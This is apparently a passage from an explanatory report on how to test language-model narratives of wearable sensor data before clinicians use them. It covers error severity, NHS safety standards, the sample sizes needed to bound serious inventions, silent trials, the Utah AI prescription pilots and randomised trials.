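
| Error in the narrative | Worst plausible result for one patient | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Step count wrong by 500 | Inconvenience | Minor |
| "You were stressed on Thursday", with no self-report | Brief upset | Minor |
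| Worsening sleep described as improving | An ineffective treatment continues | Significant |
| Invented thoughts of self-harm | An unnecessary emergency intervention, with severe distress | Considerable |
| Omitted hour of fast heartbeat at rest | Death from an undiagnosed illness | Major |
| Missed thoughts of self-harm, or a false statement that there were none | Suicide | Major |

How serious an error is depends on the intended use. A wrong step count matters little in a coaching app, but it could matter a lot to a surgeon judging a patient's recovery.

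The scale also rises with the number of people affected, and it rates multiple deaths, but not a single death, as "catastrophic". Software can repeat the same mistake for many people, so a fault that hides reports of self-harm would probably belong in that top level. Asgari and colleagues' likelihood scale suits a widely used product less well, because its lowest band covers everything below 1%. A service that wrote 100,000 narratives a week could make 900 serious errors a week and stay in that band.

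### What the NHS already requires

England has two safety standards for health software, DCB0129 for manufacturers and DCB0160 for the organisations that use their products. DCB0129 requires the manufacturer to appoint a clinical safety officer, keep a log of hazards and write a clinical safety case report, as the NHS's *DCB standards vs ISO 14971* explains. ISO 14971 also covers risks to users and the environment.

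Health and care bodies currently have a legal duty only to "have regard to" the two standards, which is weaker than a duty to comply with them. Changes to the law in 2025 and 2026 created a duty to comply and extended it to IT suppliers, but that duty is likely to take effect only through future revisions, according to NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*.

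The current requirements date from 2018, and NHS England accepts that they do not adequately address the risks of AI. It held 11 focus groups in 2025 with manufacturers, care providers and safety specialists. All of them wanted the requirements to remain mandatory, and they widely supported stricter rules for higher-risk products.

### A safety case for sensor narratives

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It breaks a general claim, such as "this summary is safe for a psychiatrist to read before an appointment", into smaller claims that a test could disprove. Some of the following are methods already in use, and others are proposals.

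| Claim | Test | Existing practice or proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Every statement has a source | Trace it to a measurement or to the patient's own words | Doctors do this with consultation transcripts; for sensor data it is a proposal |
| The narrative includes important events | Measure event recall at each level of severity | Researchers measure recall; separating it by severity is a proposal |
| Serious inventions are rare | Compare narratives with the original records | Existing practice for consultation notes; a proposal for sensor data |
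| The content depends on this patient's data | Run the sensor-shuffle test and compare the score with a fixed narrative's | Researchers use the first; the second is a proposal |
| Gaps do not turn into symptoms | Delete readings and generate the narrative again | Researchers test factual questions this way; for narratives it is a proposal |
| Stated probabilities are right | Compare them with what patients later report | Existing practice for prediction models; a proposal for narratives |
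| The same data give the same findings | Generate each narrative several times | Researchers do this with chatbots; as a release requirement it is a proposal |
| Results hold across people and devices | Report each group separately | Existing practice in some clinical AI studies |
| An update has not made the product worse | Repeat the tests before release | A proposal for narratives |

Each sentence the model writes should link to the readings, times and calculation behind it. "Heart rate stayed above 90 from 05:00 to 06:00" would link to that hour's readings and to the rule that flagged them. A sentence about how the patient felt would link to the patient's answer and its date. Asgari and colleagues' review software does something similar for consultation notes by highlighting the closest matching sentences in the transcript.

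These links can help readers as well as testers. *An Open Book, On Whose Terms?* concludes from its literature review that naming the source, as in "watch sensors indicated walking", builds families' trust better than a bare "70% probability of walking". A reviewer still has to judge whether the source supports the sentence, because software that checks only whether a link exists would accept "the patient is depressed" with a link to three nights of short sleep.

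To test how a model handles missing data, a tester can take a complete four-week record, delete eight days and compare the model's narratives of the two versions. The second narrative should mention the gap and should not report a decline that is absent from the first. Deleting days at random is the easier test. People may stop wearing a watch when they feel worse, so the tester should also try deleting the least active days. The model can't recover what happened on those days, but its narrative should express less certainty about the trend.

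The probabilities a model states should match how often the symptoms occur. If 300 narratives about different patients each give a 25% chance of low mood, about 75 of those patients should report it, though chance alone could put the number anywhere from about 60 to 90. A model that gave everyone the group's base rate would also pass this test, so the evaluation must also check that the model generally gives higher probabilities to patients who have the symptom than to patients who don't.

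A repeatability test that runs the model twice on the same data reveals only the statements that vary most between runs. If a false sentence appears in one run out of ten, five runs have a 41% chance of producing it at least once, and it takes 29 runs to raise that chance to 95%. Testers could reserve 29 runs for the records where an error would do the most harm.

Good results among volunteers may not apply to a clinic's patients, because people who own wearables may be richer and more health-conscious than average. *Personalized health coaching via coachable health age and counterfactual wearable trajectories* (2026) acknowledges this about its own field. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* treats fairness checks across groups and stress tests, such as scans distorted by metal implants, as core requirements before live use. Stress tests for a watch would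 include data recorded with a loose strap, during a long flight and across a change of device halfway through the month.

A maker would be wise to repeat its tests after changing the prompt or the software that prepares the data, as well as after changing the model. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026) tested 34 models on 200 multiple-choice radiology questions under six conditions. The conditions explained more of the variation in every safety measure than the model family did. Adding evidence written by clinicians raised average accuracy from 73.5% to 94.1% and cut high-risk errors from 12.0% to 2.6%. Automatic document retrieval and extra computing time improved some measures but did not make the answers as safe. Narratives may behave differently from multiple-choice answers.

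Some test records must stay hidden from the developers. Asgari and colleagues reduced major omissions from 61 to 0 over successive versions of one prompt. Their method compares versions on the same consultations, which makes the comparison fair but lets developers fit a prompt to those cases. Checking whether the improvement carries over requires new records.

### How many narratives to check

Suppose that a proportion *p* of narratives contains a serious invention. If the narratives are independent, the chance of finding none in *n* of them is:

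chance of no serious inventions = (1 − *p*)^*n*

The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%. Any higher rate would have produced a clean sample less than one time in twenty. Solving for *p* gives:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.

| Narratives checked, with no serious inventions | Upper bound on the true rate |
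|---|---|
| 39 | 7.7% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

Experts rated 39 of LENS's narratives. Even if none had contained serious inventions, the true rate of serious inventions could still have been as high as about 1 narrative in 13. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 1,000 would take about 3,000 narratives, all without serious inventions.

If the sample contains one serious invention, the maker can still support that claim, but the bound rises to about 4.7/*n*, so the sample has to grow to about 4,700. With two, it has to grow to about 6,300. The maker should choose the sample size and the rule for extending it beforehand, so that it can't keep checking until the result looks good.

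The true rate of serious inventions also needs to be far below the limit for a product to pass reliably. At a rate of 1 in 2,000, half the limit, a product would have only a 22% chance of getting through 3,000 narratives without a serious invention. At 1 in 10,000, the chance would be 74%.

These figures assume that reviewers notice every serious invention. If they notice 80%, the bound becomes 3/(0.8 × *n*), and supporting the same claim requires 3,750 narratives. Testers can estimate the share that reviewers notice by planting known errors among the real narratives.

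The number of records needed to test for rare omissions has to be calculated separately. For example, a product that receives patients' answers as well as sensor data may be expected to pass on any report of self-harm. To show that it misses fewer than 1% of these reports, reviewers need 300 records that contain one, with no misses. Thoughts of self-harm appeared in 8.8% of the self-reports in the LENS study. At that rate, a random sample would need about 3,400 records to include 300, so it is quicker to select such records deliberately.

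### Why repeated narratives from one patient count for less

Narratives about the same person tend to be right or wrong together. If a model mistakes one man's naturally fast pulse for anxiety, it will probably repeat the mistake every week. Likewise, a second correct description of his pulse adds little information about how the model would describe anyone else.

Statisticians adjust for this with an intraclass correlation, ρ. It is 0 when narratives about one person are no more alike than narratives about different people, and 1 when they always share the same result. With *m* narratives per person:

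effective sample size = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ)

The table shows the upper bound after 3,000 clean narratives. The value of 0.2 is only an example.

| People | Narratives each | Upper bound if ρ = 0.2 | Upper bound if ρ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 1 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 300 | 10 | 0.28% | 1% |
| 100 | 30 | 0.68% | 3% |
| 40 | 75 | 1.6% | 7.5% |

In the worst case, 3,000 narratives about 40 people give hardly more assurance than 39 narratives about 39 people. A sample with no errors to compare can't reveal the true value of ρ, so the cautious choice is to count people instead of narratives.

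The same problem affects other kinds of repetition. Asgari and colleagues used the same consultations to compare prompts, and repeated runs like these are better evidence about the prompts than about how a model would handle new patients. A software fault can also affect every user on the same day, so reviewers should spread their sample over many weeks.

### Silent trials

Testing on old records can't show how well a product will work with future patients and devices. A silent trial, also called shadow mode, runs the software on new patients in real time without showing its output to the clinicians treating them.

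In one silent trial, a model for detecting blocked kidneys in infants fell from an AUC of 0.90 to 0.50, no better than guessing. *The silent trial* traces the failure partly to a different mix of ages, a change in which kidney was blocked, and a new image format. After these problems were corrected, the model scored between 0.85 and 0.91 on two further sets of patients. A new watch model or a revised sleep algorithm could cause a similar drop in the accuracy of sensor narratives.

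Hospitals already use silent trials, also called shadow mode, to test AI. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes an AI system that ran in shadow mode in the NHS, where staff used the results to prepare a DCB0160 safety case. But *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a review of how clinical AI performs after development, reports a lack of formal guidance on silent trials. It also found little direct evidence on how organisations monitor AI models in routine care or decide to retire them.

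For sensor narratives, the software could write a summary before each appointment and store it unread. Reviewers would later compare each summary with the sensor record, the patient's answers and the clinician's findings. The trial would still need a safeguard for emergencies, such as the automated alerts in the LENS study, because researchers can't leave a report of suicidal thoughts unread.

A silent trial measures the text but not what clinicians do with it. Measuring that requires a small live study in which researchers record how clinicians use the narratives, which errors they catch and whether they ask patients fewer questions.

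### Staged release and the Utah pilot

In a staged release, the maker starts with full human review and relaxes it as evidence accumulates. A current example is a Utah pilot, begun in the autumn of 2026, in which an AI system from Nolla Health prescribes topical acne treatments to adults. The system uses facial images and structured clinical information, not sensor data from a watch or phone.

Published accounts agree on the stages but differ on the details:

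| Stage | ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) | ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| First 100 patients | A physician approves every prescription beforehand | Two physicians approve every prescription beforehand |
| Up to 500 patients | A physician reviews prescriptions afterwards, daily | A physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly |
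| Later patients | A physician reviews a sample every week | A physician reviews a 10% sample every month |

ABC News took its details from the company's blog post. According to that post, each move to the next stage requires 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state.

These conditions are clear and the company published them in advance, but the samples are small. If no serious events occurred among 100 patients, the upper bound on the true rate would be 3%. With 500 patients, it would be 0.6%. Agreement in 95 of 100 cases would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from 89% to 98%. This evidence may be acceptable for acne creams, but it would be weak for a product that might miss a report of self-harm.

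Prescriptions are also easier to audit than narratives. Nolla's system can choose only from approved treatments, so a physician can agree or disagree with each choice. To audit a narrative, a physician might have to check 20 statements and also notice what was left out. Physicians in the final stage of the pilot will also review every case with a side effect, which helps them find mistakes outside the sample. Omitting a heart event from a narrative causes no rash or complaint that would prompt a review, so reviewers of sensor narratives would depend more on random samples.

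The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), which also covers testing, bars the company from using its terms of service to disclaim liability for physical, medical or legal harm from the system's outputs. The agreement lasts 12 months, is not a state endorsement and doesn't waive federal law. The law professor Sara Gerke told ASCO AI in Oncology that the pilot raises the question of whether the system is a medical device that needs FDA review.

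An earlier Utah pilot suggests that the first stage can take a long time. An AI system from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions for 192 drugs, including some for depression. Physicians were due to check the first 250 patients in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards, according to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*. After five months, the pilot was still in its first phase. Doctronic's own physicians had agreed with 91% of the renewals the system recommended, as Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports, and the state had started an independent review.

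A release plan for sensor narratives should also include conditions for restoring full review. The maker could commit in advance to restoring it after one missed report of self-harm, a change of model or a drop in event recall.

### Trials that measure patients' health

An accurate narrative may make no difference to anyone's health. *AI as an intervention* argues that researchers should judge medical AI by its effect on patients, as they would a treatment. The most direct test is a randomised trial, in which researchers randomly choose who gets the product.

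No completed randomised trial appears to have tested whether giving clinicians narratives of sensor data improves their patients' health. The nearest studies differ from that test in important ways:

| Study | What the researchers did | Why it doesn't settle the question |
|---|---|---|
| *Bloom* | Compared users of a language-model activity coach with a control group | The difference in activity was inconclusive |
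| *LLM-Enhanced Wearables* | Sent wearable summaries to 20 students for four days | Students rated their own understanding |
| *Exploring AI-Augmented Sensemaking* | Gave 16 clinicians AI summaries of patient data | The data were synthetic and no patients were present |
| *Blinded Multi-Rater Comparative Evaluation* | Compared a model's explanations of glucose-sensor data with clinicians' explanations | Raters judged the text, not patients' health |

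*Bloom* (2025) has the most relevant design. People with the coach spent 5.6 times as long in the app each day as the control group. Activity rose in both groups. The control group had a larger early rise and a steeper later decline, but the researchers could not rule out chance. Time spent in a health app is therefore a poor substitute for measuring health outcomes.

In *LLM-Enhanced Wearables for Comprehensible Health Guidance in LMICs* (2026), students' ratings of how well they understood their health data rose from 3.05 to 3.60 out of 5. A clear but false summary could produce the same rise. *Exploring AI-Augmented Sensemaking of Patient-Generated Health Data* (2026) had too few clinicians to detect small or medium effects. *Blinded Multi-Rater Comparative Evaluation of a Large Language Model and Clinician-Authored Responses* (2026) calls for prospective studies of workload, consultations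 and patient outcomes.

Some evidence on coaching is more encouraging. *Uncertainty-aware federated temporal learning with explainable LLM-based coaching* describes an eight-week study of HealthGuru, a sleep coach that combines a language model with Oura ring data, which reported better sleep. *An App and Human Coaches Went Head to Head on Diabetes Prevention* (Fitness, Health and Nutrition, 2026) covers a year-long randomised trial of 368 adults with prediabetes. In that trial, 31.7% of people with an automated coaching app and a smart scale met their weight and blood-sugar goals, compared with 31.9% of people with human coaches. The trial did not test sensor narratives, but it shows that researchers can measure the health effects of automated coaching.

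*The Effects of AI-Guided Exercise and a Smart Ring on Arterial Stiffness* describes a planned randomised trial of Oura's language-model coach, with the stiffness of participants' arteries as an outcome. The researchers will use the commercial version of the coach with an extra prompt about exercise. Because Oura maintains the system, the researchers will need to record any updates during the trial. Landi (2026), in *HLTH26*, reports that Apple began a study in November 2026 that aims to recruit 200,000 Americans. Its purpose is to learn how people use conversational health AI, not whether the answers are correct or improve health.

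A trial of narratives for clinicians should have three groups: usual care, sensor data shown as a chart, and the same data with a narrative. Without the chart group, researchers couldn't tell whether any benefit came from the text or from the measurements. Text may have an effect of its own. *Large language models for promoting physical activity* cites a study in which written descriptions of activity prompted more reflection than charts alone.

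Such a trial would need about 385 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in recovery from 50% to 60%. If no one in a group of 385 suffered serious harm, the upper bound on the rate of serious harm would still be 0.8%. A trial can show an average benefit, but finding rare errors also takes a large audit of the text and monitoring after release.

Three existing guidelines list what researchers should report at different stages:

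| Guideline | Type of study | Examples of what to report |
|---|---|---|
| TRIPOD-LLM | Development and testing of language models in healthcare | Model version, prompts, data and how people judged the output |
| DECIDE-AI | Early use in live care | How clinicians used the system, errors and changes during the study |
| CONSORT-AI | Randomised trials | Exact version, handling of input data and analysis of errors |

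Reporting guidelines such as CONSORT-AI make studies easier to check and compare, but they don't set a minimum for how safe or effective a product must be. A trial report can follow CONSORT-AI in full even if the trial found that the product harmed patients.

### The cost of testing and the cost of waiting

A large company could afford to have clinicians check the text. Asgari and colleagues had two doctors review each note and paid each doctor £5 per note. At that rate, reviewing 3,000 narratives would cost £30,000, plus the cost of senior clinicians' time to settle disagreements. Sensor records would probably take longer to check than transcripts. If each reviewer needed 20 minutes per narrative, the work would take 2,000 hours, which would make it impractical to repeat after every small update. Software could rerun the automated tests after each update, and clinicians could repeat the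 full review after major changes.

Randomised trials cost far more, and slow approval can also hurt patients. In its *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the Utah Department of Commerce weighed the risks of the prescription-renewal pilot against the harm from missed medication. Up to 500,000 people in Utah lack adequate access to behavioural healthcare, according to state figures in PYMNTS's *States Move to License AI Doctors as the FDA Steps Back*.

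This argument is stronger for prescription renewals than for written summaries of sensor data. A renewal gives a patient medicine they might otherwise go without, while a summary of sleep data provides no treatment and creates no new appointments. The summary's likely benefits are a better-prepared consultation or an earlier warning, and a trial would have to show that patients get them.

Asgari and colleagues cite an estimate that clinical notes written by people contain an average of one error and four omissions. Notes by their own clinicians contained slightly more invented statements than the language model's but fewer omissions. Requiring perfection would therefore rule out even software that was safer than current practice.

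In current practice, often nobody reads the sensor record. If a narrative omits a fast heartbeat that no clinician would have seen, the patient may be no worse off. The harm is greater when the narrative wrongly reports a normal heart rate, or when a clinician relies on the narrative and skips a question. False reassurance and invented symptoms are risks that the product creates, so they deserve the strictest limits.

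Following the tiered approach that the NHS focus groups supported, the required evidence could increase with the possible harm. This scheme is a proposal:

| Intended use | Minimum evidence |
|---|---|
| The wearer reads values and trends without medical interpretation | Automated checks of every value, plus missing-data and repeatability tests |
| A clinician reads measured changes and events before an appointment | The full safety case, about 3,000 clean narratives from different people, a silent trial and a small live study |
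| The text infers symptoms or influences treatment | All of the above, plus a randomised trial with patient outcomes |

No amount of testing would justify inferring from a watch record alone whether a patient has suicidal thoughts. If the patient has answered a question about self-harm, ordinary software should copy the answer into the summary word for word and alert a responsible person. If nobody has asked, the summary should include that fact.
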